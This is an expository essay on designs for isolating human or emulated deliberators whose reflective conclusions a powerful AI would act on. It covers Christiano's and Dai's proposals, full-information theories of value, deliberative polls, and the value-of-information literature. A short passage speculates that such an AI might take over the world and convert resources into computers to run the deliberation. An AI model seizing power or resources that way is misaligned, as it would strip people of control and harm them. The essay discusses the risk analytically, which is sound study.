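# Information access and insulation in sealed deliberation environments

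## What a sealed deliberation environment is and why anyone would want one

A sealed deliberation environment is a place, real or simulated, where people reflect on what matters while someone cuts off or controls their contact with the outside. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. A few proposals in the field would have a powerful AI, called the outer AI, act on whatever the people inside eventually conclude. These people, who may be real or simulated, are called the deliberators. The older idea of "AI boxing" is to confine a dangerous AI so that it cannot influence anyone, whereas a sealed deliberation environment isolates people to protect them.

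### Pointing an AI at a conclusion nobody has reached

Nobody can write down what an AI should value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses happiness as an example. Programming languages have no word for it, so a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would first have to define it in terms a computer can handle. Philosophers have been trying to define happiness for more than two thousand years.

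Building AI to serve what people want today may be a mistake. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, look at humanity's moral track record and judge that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. An AI locked into the respectable opinion of 1700 would have accepted the slave trade. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a fixed set of values may be wrong and unable to adapt, while values that evolve freely may drift until nobody now alive would recognize them as moral.

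Indirect normativity, which is Bostrom's term, tries to get around this by defining the AI's goal through a process that would work out what is good. The entry in EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of pointing the AI at what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has it as a formula. Let w be a possible world, meaning one complete way that things could turn out. Then:

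U(w) = how good I would judge w to be at the end of an idealized reflection

The AI picks the action with the highest expected U. The formula is short because the word "idealized" leaves nearly everything unspecified, including how long the reflection lasts, who takes part, what they can read, and who can talk to them. A sealed deliberation environment is one way to specify these details, and people have specified them quite differently.

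### Three designs

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) set out what was, to his knowledge, the first precise version. It involves only one person. H is the mathematical model that best explains detailed measurements of that person's brain. This makes H a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as that person would. T is an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory, which could be specified by the standard mathematical definition of a Turing machine or by a formal description of the programming language Python running without memory limits. H works at T for as long as H likes.

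The deliberation produces a number, and the outer AI's whole goal is to make that number high. With unlimited computing power, the deliberator can simulate the outer AI, watch how it behaves, and set the number based on that behavior. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* simplifies the scheme to a brain that spends centuries reflecting on the good, after which the AI adopts whatever utility function (a rule that scores possible worlds) the brain arrives at.

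The seal is very tight because H and T are fixed mathematical objects, so nobody outside can send the deliberator a message once the definition exists. The deliberator can meet only strangers simulated by their own computer. Christiano claimed that the goal was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without any caveats would not obviously lead to disaster. He did not present the result as a solution to the control problem, and he told readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values.

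Readers worried about the deliberator, and one imagined being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend a lifetime on a single moral question. That person might well become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, and perhaps give the wrong answer out of spite, and a faithful simulation would do the same. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would be unlikely to stay in a bare room. They would probably start by building a very pleasant place to work and creating colleagues, perhaps from copies of themselves. This is a reasonable reply, but it means one person has to found a society and keep everyone in it sane before work on the moral question begins.

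Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of alignment proposals, suggested in 2018 that the designers should supply all this at the start. His deliberators are whole-brain emulations living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company. The familiar surroundings spare them from situations so new that their moral instincts no longer apply. Being in a virtual environment also protects them from powerful agents in the physical world who might want to manipulate them. The outer AI's final goal then refers to the group's reflective equilibrium, the state in which their principles and their particular judgments no longer conflict.

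An AI probably could not compute that equilibrium early on, so Dai added a hint. The designers tell the AI that, for the time being, it can serve its final goal by learning from actual people. Those people might later suffer value corruption, a change in what they care about that they would not endorse on careful reflection. If so, the AI can stop relying on them once it is capable enough to work out what to do directly from the emulations' verdict. The emulations preserve a version of human judgment that events in the world cannot change.

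One reader objected that people who live through a situation are better judges of it than people who consider it from a comfortable distance. Christiano answered that people in the environment need not stay comfortable, because they can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views. The objector accepted this and restated the environment's purpose as letting people have difficult experiences when they are ready for them. Deliberators would still have to judge in advance whether an experience will improve them or only change them.

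By 2021 Christiano had moved the deliberation back into the real world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) are mainly concerned with getting an AI to answer plain questions truthfully about what it predicts, such as whether somebody has tampered with a camera. In an appendix, they suppose that problem is solved and ask how honest answers to such modest questions could define a goal for the distant future, when no one today can say how good the world of a million years from now would be.

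Their answer is to ask each person only about tomorrow. The AI is considering many actions, each leading to a possible world with a slightly different version of you. In one, for example, the AI might have locked your door last night. You question the AI about these possible selves, such as whether they ate or whether anyone hurt them. Then you choose the one you would most trust to decide on your behalf, called H1. H1 chooses H2 in the same way, H2 chooses H3, and so on through a long chain. H1 and the later delegates do not exist yet, so the AI has to predict what they would say. The last delegate has had time to grow wise, and the AI acts today on its prediction of what that delegate would like. Nobody has to choose a future self. A person who is about to die, or who knows someone wiser, can delegate to another human or to a machine.

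The deliberators in this version are living people and their possible successors, who have ordinary life plus whatever tools later generations build. Their own AI guards them, gathers resources and influence on their behalf, and otherwise mostly waits for their decisions, so the seal consists of protection more than isolation. Christiano and colleagues spell out some large assumptions behind the scheme. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be easy enough for an AI that is also busy competing for power. People have to accept a long period in which AI does only the basics by present moral standards. Both the AI and the humans have to be able to reason in ways at least as complicated as the argument for the scheme.

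Small errors could also build up along the chain until the result is awful. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and compare it to everyday life, in which each of us already relies on a "bucket brigade" of later selves, each shaped by the choices of the one before. That seems right as a defence of delegation in general, but it is weaker when somebody is trying to manipulate those later selves. A person checking on tomorrow's self can see that she has eaten, but not that a clever conversation has nudged her values, so they add a tentative safeguard that averages over the different things she might have seen or heard.

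### Reasoning about the deliberation without running it

A real machine can be based on centuries of thought on an infinitely fast computer because the deliberation in these designs is a definition, and an AI can act on a definition without carrying it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's 2012 goal to the statement "let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". Nobody will ever count those primes, but a good deal about n is easy to know. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x of the numbers up to x is prime. Here ln x is roughly 9 × 10^29, which gives an estimate of n that is good enough for many purposes.

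The hope is that an AI can treat U in the same way. It may have no idea what the deliberators would conclude about how many people there ought to be, for instance, but it can still be fairly sure that they would disapprove of torture. Better hardware would improve its guesses, and the simulation never has to be run.

A real AI might not be able to make even the easy guesses. Christiano argued in 2012 that an AI capable of any reasoning humans can do will avoid whatever humans suspect is bad according to U. A critic replied with a thought experiment in which the AI gets only a cryptographic hash of the brain measurements, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse, and the definition of H begins with a brute-force search for the data that match it. The definition still picks out the same person and the same goal. Humans can still say that torture is probably bad according to U because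 they know where the hash came from, but an AI with only the formal definition cannot. Christiano suggested that the AI could borrow people's own models of one another, or just ask. The critic wanted to know what it would ask, given that nobody can formally define "torture" either.

The critic seems to have won this argument. When Christiano explained the 2021 scheme, he said his basic concern about the older one was that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Delegating to later selves mostly requires predictions that a capable AI would be making anyway. An AI seeking power for itself must already plan for resources that its future copies will use to get more resources, and so on. An AI working for people needs the same kind of planning and must also understand what those people mean by "safe", but it does not have to predict what they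 will ultimately want.

Another early worry was that the outer AI might try to run the deliberation after all. An AI that cares only about the answer could turn everything in reach into computers to get it, and it would have no instruction to avoid harming people until the answer arrived. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to realize it should take over the world could probably also realize it should do so gently. He worried more that, with realistic computing power, such an AI would never manage to do anything.

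### Does this only hand the problem to someone else?

Mitchell Porter, a regular participant in those discussions, thought in 2012 that the whole approach had "zero practical value". He wrote it out as two commands in mock computer code, one to make a causal model of a researcher and one to ask the model to solve the problem. He pointed out that each command hides a task that nobody knows how to do. He expected somebody to build a non-human AI before anyone had the hardware and the neuroscience to emulate a human brain, so the plan would come too late.

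Porter's alternative was to do the work directly by finding out how people actually make decisions, improving that decision procedure by its own standards so that it becomes what people would wish it to be, and then building an AI that uses it. He asked his readers to imagine designing an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists study. They would start by working out how the worm makes decisions, and wouldn't think to upload worms and have them figure it out. He conceded that the human case is much harder, but saw no reason for it to be different in kind.

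Porter's opponents denied that the plan needs working brain emulation. They argued that a designer can put "do what this process would conclude" into an AI that starts on weak hardware, and that a probable answer is good enough. People make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and it would be odd if a strong AI could not. The opponents also asked Porter to show progress with his direct approach, since the indirect one was at least definite enough to criticize. Christiano's own reason for the indirect approach was that if catastrophe is close, it makes sense to spend the available effort on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

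These replies answer the charge that the plan must wait for science-fiction technology. They are less effective against the charge of evasion, about which Porter was at least half right. A designer who hands over the moral philosophy must still decide the conditions in which it gets done. If a reasonable person spends five hundred years deliberating in bad conditions, the outer AI will faithfully act on the resulting errors.

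### What has to get in

The deliberators need protection from manipulation, meaning influence that someone chooses for its effect on another person's conclusions and that the person would reject if they understood how it worked. In 2018, Dai considered the obvious defence, total isolation. He noted that it would have to cover other humans as well as AIs, because any friend might be passing on words that an AI had composed. Although it would keep manipulators out, he advised against it because it would be "highly detrimental to one's own moral development".

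People often improve their moral views because somebody tells them a fact they had missed or an argument they hadn't heard, but manipulation takes the same form. Dai saw no clear way to tell the two apart. Making the environment pleasant and then sealing it doesn't help much, because deliberators who start out with a mistake would have only each other to correct it.

So the seal needs openings, and each of them calls for its own decision. A channel is any route by which something can influence the deliberators. The main ones are these:

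- background knowledge, such as a library of science, history and philosophy that the deliberators have from the beginning
- messages from outside, which a person, a rule or an AI screens before they arrive
- computing power, anything from a desk calculator to Christiano's unlimited machine
- AI assistants, which the deliberators might receive from the designers or build for themselves
- news of outside events, including the news that they are living in a simulation, if they are

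## What the deliberators need to know

Even in the most tightly sealed design, an emulated person brings background knowledge in memory. Christiano's lone deliberator of 2012 starts with whatever that person had learned by the day their brain was measured. Designers of a longer deliberation would want to add a library, and what belongs in it depends on which kinds of ignorance they hope to cure. Deliberators can lack general facts about the world, such as how nervous systems produce pain; moral and philosophical arguments; first-hand experience, which books convey badly or not at all; and facts about particular people and events, such as who is ill today.

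### A game that needs all four

Deliberators would need all of these to work through an example Wei Dai gave in 2018. He was replying to a reader who distrusted reflection and thought gut instinct was the better safety check, since a person with a grand theory of society may conclude that a whole class of people has to die, and only revulsion holds them back. Dai answered that our instincts formed in a narrow range of situations and we can't rely on them outside it. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May you shut it down? Does it help if you save the game first, even if you never plan to resume it? What if you can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a random seed, or if other copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy? Do you owe the creatures happier lives than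 the game would give them?

Dai thinks leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default either. If shutting it down is fine, keeping it running would waste resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

A deliberator who lacks any one of four things can reason carefully and still get the answer wrong. The first is a general fact, namely whether creatures of this kind feel anything, if anybody can establish that. The second is the arguments about whether an identical copy counts a second time. The third is experience of what the creatures' lives are like from the inside, which perhaps no human can have. The fourth is a particular fact that somebody has to check, namely whether those other copies really are running.

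The discussion that followed shows what argument contributes. One participant tried a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to the irreversible destruction of a unique store of knowledge and experience because it deprives the rest of society. Under this principle, you may stop the game if you save it and might resume it, and you may delete identical copies when you need the resources. Dai then imagined a universe of two isolated computers with one creature on each, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. Because it never had access to the other's experiences, it deprives itself of nothing, so the principle permits the destruction. The participant answered that the principle was only meant for realistic cases. Dai had exposed an existing weakness in the principle by changing the case, without any new facts about computers, and a library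 of pure science would not have supplied that objection.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several cases in which people would change their minds if they knew more. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no inner life, and he would stop caring in this way if he knew. He lacks a general fact about what such machines are. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also sees no moral difference between the two. He has the facts but needs an argument that makes him give up one of these views. Denny knows that donating $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives, but he leans towards buying a grand piano instead. If he saw those lives saved, or imagined it vividly enough, he would donate.

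Deliberators can often do without facts about particular people. They can conclude that a patient in a certain state should get a certain treatment and leave the outer AI to find out who is in that state. The 2021 delegation scheme is an exception, because someone choosing which future self to trust has to know whether that self came to harm last night, which they can't look up in an encyclopedia.

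### What a fully informed person would want

The simplest policy is to let all information in. Free information never makes an ideal reasoner's choices worse on average. Similarly, one influential family of theories in moral philosophy holds that what is good for you is whatever you would want if you were fully informed.

The idea dates back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how later versions grew more demanding. In the crudest version, something is good for me if I desire it, but I might desire a strong drug because I don't know its long-term effects. So the person whose desires count must know the consequences. Someone choosing between two films could know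 everything about both and still not know how each would affect them, so they must also have experienced the alternatives, which ultimately means having lived every life open to them. They also need the intelligence to understand all this, and enough rationality for their desires to reflect it.

Richard Brandt's 1979 version defined a person's utility as the satisfaction of the desires they would have if fully informed. He imagined a sort of therapy in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and he counted the desires that survive as rational. One difficulty is that the informed self has different needs. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 give the example of a person who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it is showing. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up.

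Peter Railton's answer, in 1986, was to make the informed self an adviser. In Shemmer's compact version:

x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want x

Like the formula U(w) for indirect normativity, this has an idealized judge evaluate a life that the judge is not living. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at, "coherent extrapolated volition", applies a similar idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were.

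Turning the judge into an adviser creates a new problem, because a well-informed adviser may not be kind. If my informed self wants leisure for himself and hard labour for me, Shemmer says, we should conclude that he perversely wants to see me suffer, not that labour is good for me. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Deliberators are in the adviser's position towards everyone outside, and even a complete library wouldn't ensure that they are benevolent.

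Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. For example, if someone freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much discomfort this causes. But if she has no empathy herself, she may be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than a chocolate-hater would be by the order of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self. Norlin (1995), whose review of Rosati's article supplied the chocolate comparison, thought it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care. The question also matters in practice for a sealed environment, since the people outside may have to live with conclusions that make sense only to someone who has been inside.

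### Nobody can hold every experience at once

The requirement that the judge should have lived all the relevant lives drew the heaviest criticism. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable because some lives can only be evaluated by living them, and living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias.

If an informed judge lives the lives she must compare one after another, each life affects how she experiences the next. Someone who has been a monk and then a trader might have reached a different judgment had she been a trader first. Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible solution. The judge would forget each life before living the next, then regain all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a devout life alongside a hundred others may be very unlike living it devoutly, and her present outlook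 may prevent her from judging it fairly. The process might also drive her insane. Even if she stayed sane, she might see her original self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and advise that self to die.

Rosati reached a similar conclusion by asking what sort of person the judge could be. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy, because eating one doesn't change your tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because fully appreciating each takes a particular kind of person. In Norlin's summary, someone who could fully appreciate both would be so much of a chameleon that no independent personality would be left to prefer one. Murphy (1999) quotes a similar remark by Sobel, that the limitations these theories idealize away help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

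These objections should worry the designers of a sealed environment less than they worry a philosopher who wants a definition of the good. In a discussion of Sobel's paper, one reader imagined Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Anybody can tell which life is better without living either. Gwern Branwen, in *Against utilitarianism*, says Sobel's argument rests on the premise that the judge must never err, and thinks this premise would rule out every moral system. Without it, a judge who sometimes contradicts herself is acceptable. Norlin similarly argues that Rosati's objection works against a judge who knows everything there is to know, but not against one who knows everything she is capable of knowing.

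Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest dividing the work among many simulated versions of the person, which start from different times and develop along different paths. Some of these versions would then sit in a parliament, where they vote and trade. No member has to hold incompatible experiences, which avoids the problems with amnesia. They acknowledge that no member could compare their own life with all the others, and that if most paths lead to madness, mad members would decide the vote in a parliament picked at random.

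A sealed environment with many deliberators is already something like this parliament. One person can spend ten years in a religious order while another brings up children, and then they can talk. But everyone has to rely on testimony about most of what matters. Someone who has never felt religious awe has to decide how much weight to give to a colleague who has, and may suspect that the colleague simply got attached to the feeling.

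### Which ideal self?

Calling a moderate amount of error acceptable assumes that there is a right answer for the judge to be near. The philosopher David Enoch illustrated this with a watch, in a 2005 passage that Gwern quotes. We keep a watch's batteries charged because the time is a fact independent of the watch, and a good watch tracks it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to care about the batteries. Philosophers who hold that things are valuable for you because your idealized self would value them have the same trouble explaining why that self should be informed at all, and why it should be informed in one way more than another.

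Carlsmith leaned towards this view but has written about what bothers him in it. If programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a slot in a robot's code, you could check that the slot still held that goal however clever and knowledgeable the robot became. People have no such slot, only a jumble of feelings, habits and half-held principles that idealization is supposed to turn into coherent values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealization procedure produces, so you can't test the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

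Joe Carlsmith illustrates where full information might lead by imagining "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors, computing something for which present-day Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe warns would be a truly ridiculous mistake to choose. He may see something precious that his former self can't, or he may have become an alien with a human ancestor, and Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact of the matter.

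He finds full information more compelling than other ways of idealizing a person. Somebody who has it and thinks there are no independent truths about value has nothing more to learn from the world, and so nothing left to wait for. But he sees problems with every way he considers of picking out the right procedure, whether we specify it independently of the person's attitudes, by their current attitudes, or by those of an idealized self. He ends up thinking that hypothetical selves have as much authority over a person as that person chooses to give them.

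That conclusion is a more serious problem for sealed deliberation than it first appears. A person listening to Galaxy Joe can still choose the puppies. But if the designers build an outer AI that must act on the verdict, they give up that choice for everyone, and the AI will go ahead with the mirrors.

### Waterboarding and the comfortable judge

In 2018, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that Dai's deliberators could judge well from a comfortable distance. When Dai asked for an example, Shah quoted a passage about the journalist Christopher Hitchens. In the usual telling, Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate terrorists, volunteered to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. The passage compares this to Mary's Room, a thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Hitchens must have known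 beforehand that waterboarding was very unpleasant, since otherwise nobody would think it useful, yet he seems to have learned something from the experience.

Christopher Hitchens was waterboarded for the August 2008 issue of Vanity Fair, and the Los Angeles Times (2008) quoted his conclusion that if waterboarding is not torture, "then there is no such thing as torture". Whether the experience changed his mind is much less certain. *Did Christopher Hitchens change his mind about waterboarding?* examines his earlier views and reports no article or interview in which he defended the practice outright. There were hints, such as his use of the phrase "rough interrogation" for a case that involved waterboarding. Malcolm Nance, a military officer who had argued with him about it, said that Hitchens had been a proponent of torture and that the experience changed his mind. The author thought Nance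 was prone to exaggeration but judged the story probably true, with less conviction on Hitchens's part than people usually suppose. One commenter suspected that Hitchens had already worked out the answer and was waterboarded to make his position more credible.

So one famous man is weak evidence, but experiments give Shah's general point better support. *What Constitutes Torture?*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports four experiments on whether people would classify particular interrogation tactics as torture. Participants who were feeling even a mild version of the pain that a tactic produces were more likely to call it torture, or unethical, than participants who were not. The fourth experiment indicated that this difference arose because people who were not in pain underestimated the pain, rather than because people in pain exaggerated it.

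Deliberators in a pleasant virtual environment will therefore tend to underestimate suffering, and deliberating together won't correct this if everyone is comfortable. But mild discomfort was enough to shift people's judgments, so deliberators might not have to go through the worst experiences to correct for their comfort. Even so, people learn little about grief or twenty years in prison from a cold hand.

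Shah had two further reasons. One was the common worry about paternalism in charity, where well-off donors decide what poor people need. The other was that people raised in a protected place would be unfamiliar with real people's circumstances, and Dai distrusts instinct in unfamiliar circumstances.

Like Christiano, Dai replied that protected deliberators can choose such experiences when they are ready, and he explicitly included waterboarding. He wasn't sure whether people should discover their values through experience or deliberation, and thought they should first deliberate about that.

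Shah then took back his statement about trusting real humans more, but he still had a narrower worry, that an idealized human would presumably choose not to be waterboarded, even when the experience matters for deciding what to do for somebody else.

I don't think anyone answered that, and it is Shemmer's gap between adviser and advised over again.

 

It is also close to a danger that Dai himself had raised, that deliberators might look after their own interests instead of the interests of the people they are deciding for. Permission to have a terrible experience does little if no deliberator has a motive to use it. Designers could ask for volunteers, or require deliberators to have some experience of pain before voting on it, but then the designers would again be choosing the experiences.

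### How the starting library can settle the answer

Books involve the same kind of choice. Carlsmith asks us to imagine a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. If you read it, you will think it showed you a more compelling way to live, but if you don't, you will go on seeing it as a kind of brainwashing.

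If one sealed environment contains the novel and an otherwise identical one does not, the first group may settle on egoism and the second on altruism. Each will be content with its conclusion however long it reflects, and neither will have made a mistake that the other could point to. Whoever chose the books will have decided the outcome before the deliberation began, perhaps without noticing, since leaving a book out is as much a decision as including it.

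The library's date also matters. Don Loeb, a critic of full-information theories, considered limiting the relevant information to the science of the person's own day, and thought this would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. A sealed library has the same limitation unless the deliberators can do their own research. They can work out new mathematics by reasoning alone, but if the library is wrong about which animals feel pain, they may never find out.

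The way material is presented can also influence the deliberators. Loeb (1995) raises this objection to Brandt under the heading "manner of presentation", and he blames the failure of all these theories on their causal approach, which asks what a person would want as a result of having the information. The same facts about factory farming might have one effect as a table of figures and another as a film. A designer who supplies only tables still influences the deliberators, who would then be like Denny with his piano.

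### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

People have been running small, short versions of this for decades. A citizens' jury brings together a dozen or two ordinary people for several days to hear witnesses and recommend a policy. In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers survey a random sample of a few hundred people and send them briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts, and take the survey again.

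Opinions can move a long way during deliberation. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls on how to meet future demand. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. In 2019, the America in One Room poll gathered more than 500 registered voters to discuss five national issues over a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Each party moved away from a position associated with its own side, so a simple slant in the booklet is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

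The organizers' main safeguard is to have people on opposing sides check the briefing. In Texas, advisory groups that included consumer advocates, environmentalists and large industrial customers reviewed the materials before any participant saw them. This works when opposing sides already exist and can send representatives. It helps less with questions on which nobody has yet taken sides, like most of those in Dai's computer game. A panel on slavery in 1700 might have seemed balanced because its members disagreed about how to regulate it, even if none of them wanted to abolish it.

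*When Does Deliberation Begin?*, a 2003 paper by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, compared the effects of information and discussion on a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland. Twelve jurors spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They visited the site, heard background briefings and questioned witnesses before formally discussing the issue among themselves. Surveys at the start, after the information phase and at the end showed that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, before formal discussion begins.

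One jury of twelve people considering one road cannot settle the question, and the phases were not cleanly separate, since jurors could talk over lunch and knew they would have to defend their views later. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues reported a later, better-designed experiment in 2010. It was a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, on expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. They randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first, so that halfway through, each issue had one group that had discussed it on site and one that had not. Discussion had only a slight effect on views about the airport, which people had been arguing about for years, and a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few had thought about.

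The two results are more compatible than they seem. Discussion matters most when people arrive without settled views, as sealed deliberators will on most of their questions. But the Queensland jurors had also shifted their views before formal discussion began, so designers can't count on later debate to correct the effects of a one-sided library. None of these events gave one group a slanted briefing and another a balanced one, which is the comparison designers would most like to see. The events also lasted only days, and participants then went home to newspapers and neighbours who disagreed with them.

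Using several libraries is easier than making one perfectly balanced. Muehlhauser and crazy88's parliament already draws its members from different paths of development, and designers could do the same with whole groups, giving each a different selection of books in a different order and preventing the groups from talking to each other until they have reached provisional conclusions. Where the groups agree, the selection probably didn't decide the answer, unless every selection left out the same thing. One commenter on coherent extrapolated volition expected that considering every possible order of learning would produce results too varied to be useful, apart from a few well-defined areas of agreement. An outer AI that acted only on those areas would do much less than its designers had hoped, though the commenter thought it at least wouldn't do any harm.

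## When more information makes a reasoner worse off

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner with fixed values never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Withholding such evidence from this reasoner is at best harmless. A designer who wants to keep information from real deliberators must therefore identify how they, or their circumstances, differ from Good's ideal.

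### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a racehorse called Eclipse. You can estimate Eclipse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, or from that fact plus everything else you know. Ayer asked why you should bet on the second estimate when each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that you should expect to do better with the second. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

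In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives an example in which horses A and B race tomorrow and you think they are equally likely to win. A bet on either earns $1 if you are right and loses $2 if you are wrong, so you would lose 50 cents on average and should not bet. But suppose you can first hear an accurate weather forecast. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, A has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and B has the same chance in sunshine. Once you know the weather, you can bet on the likelier winner and expect to gain 25 cents.

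Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a clear, short version of the general proof. The possible findings are E₁, E₂ and so on, and exactly one of them is true. P(Eₖ) is how likely you think Eₖ is, and EU(A | Eₖ) is the expected utility of act A once you have learned Eₖ.

1. If you choose now, you have to pick a single act for all the findings. The best you can expect is the largest average: max over A of Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ).
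2. If you look first, you can pick the best act for each finding. Before looking, you expect the average of the largest values: Σ P(Eₖ) × max over A of EU(A | Eₖ).
3. The act you would have picked in step 1 is still available after every finding. The best act for each finding is therefore at least as good as that one, and the average in step 2 can't be lower than the average in step 1.

The two averages are equal only if some act is best whatever you find. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares choosing after you look to setting taxes separately for each US state. A government that can do this always does at least as well as one that must set the same taxes everywhere, because it can also choose to make them all the same.

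The guarantee holds only on average, so true evidence can still lead you to a worse choice in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which staying indoors is worth 8 to you, and going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. You think all three are equally likely, so you stay in. If you then learn, correctly, that it isn't raining, you go out. But it's windy, so you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have got by staying in.

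*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains David Blackwell's related result that someone playing alone against nature can never gain from extra noise in what she observes. A filter that blurred the messages reaching her would therefore never help her.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show that someone can gain by choosing what a fully rational person learns. We can also use the example's numbers to check whether the judge loses. She wants only to be right, and she starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which investigation to run, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena. The law makes him report the full result honestly, and the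 judge knows which investigation he chose.

If there is no evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. If the investigation settled every case, she would convict the guilty 30 percent and always be right. The prosecutor does best with a test that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three out of every seven innocent people. Here is what happens to 100 defendants:

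| | Test reports "guilty" | Test reports "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half the people with a "guilty" report are guilty. That leaves the judge indifferent, and in the model she convicts. If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the test slightly more accurate. So she convicts 60 people, although she knows that only about 30 are guilty and that he designed the test to get convictions.

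The judge correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 percent of cases, as before. Good's theorem still holds, since the evidence hasn't made her worse off by her own standard. But the prosecutor's conviction rate has gone from zero to 60 percent, and she has gained nothing. Her mistakes have also changed, from freeing 30 guilty people to imprisoning 30 innocent ones. The judge in the model counts these errors as equally bad, but for a defendant, being wrongly imprisoned is presumably worse than being wrongly freed.

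The judge would do no worse if this prosecutor were kept out of the courtroom, and 30 people would be spared. She could also raise her standard and convict only when guilt was at least 90 percent likely. His best test could then get only about three innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty. Deliberators have good reason to set a similarly high standard for endorsing anything that the outer AI could not undo.

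Now suppose the judge is naive and takes every "guilty" report at face value. The prosecutor can order a test that returns "guilty" for everybody and report each result honestly. The judge then convicts all 100 defendants and is right 30 percent of the time, so she would have done far better with no evidence. A judge who understood the test would ignore it, because it gives the same result for guilty and innocent defendants. Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory is about people who understand how the information is generated.

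So a hostile source is not enough to make information harmful to the person who receives it. At least one of these conditions has to fail too:

- she draws the right conclusions from evidence, and is certain that she will
- she knows how the evidence was chosen, including what she would have heard if the facts had been different
- she will judge outcomes by the same values afterwards
- taking in the evidence costs her nothing
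- nobody else behaves differently because of what she knows

### True reports at face value

Pettigrew's handkerchief example shows how much the second condition matters. The handkerchief in my pocket is rose, teal or ochre, and you think each is equally likely. If it is rose or teal, I'll tell you "rose or teal". If it is ochre, I'll tell you "teal or ochre". Either report would be true. You can then take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

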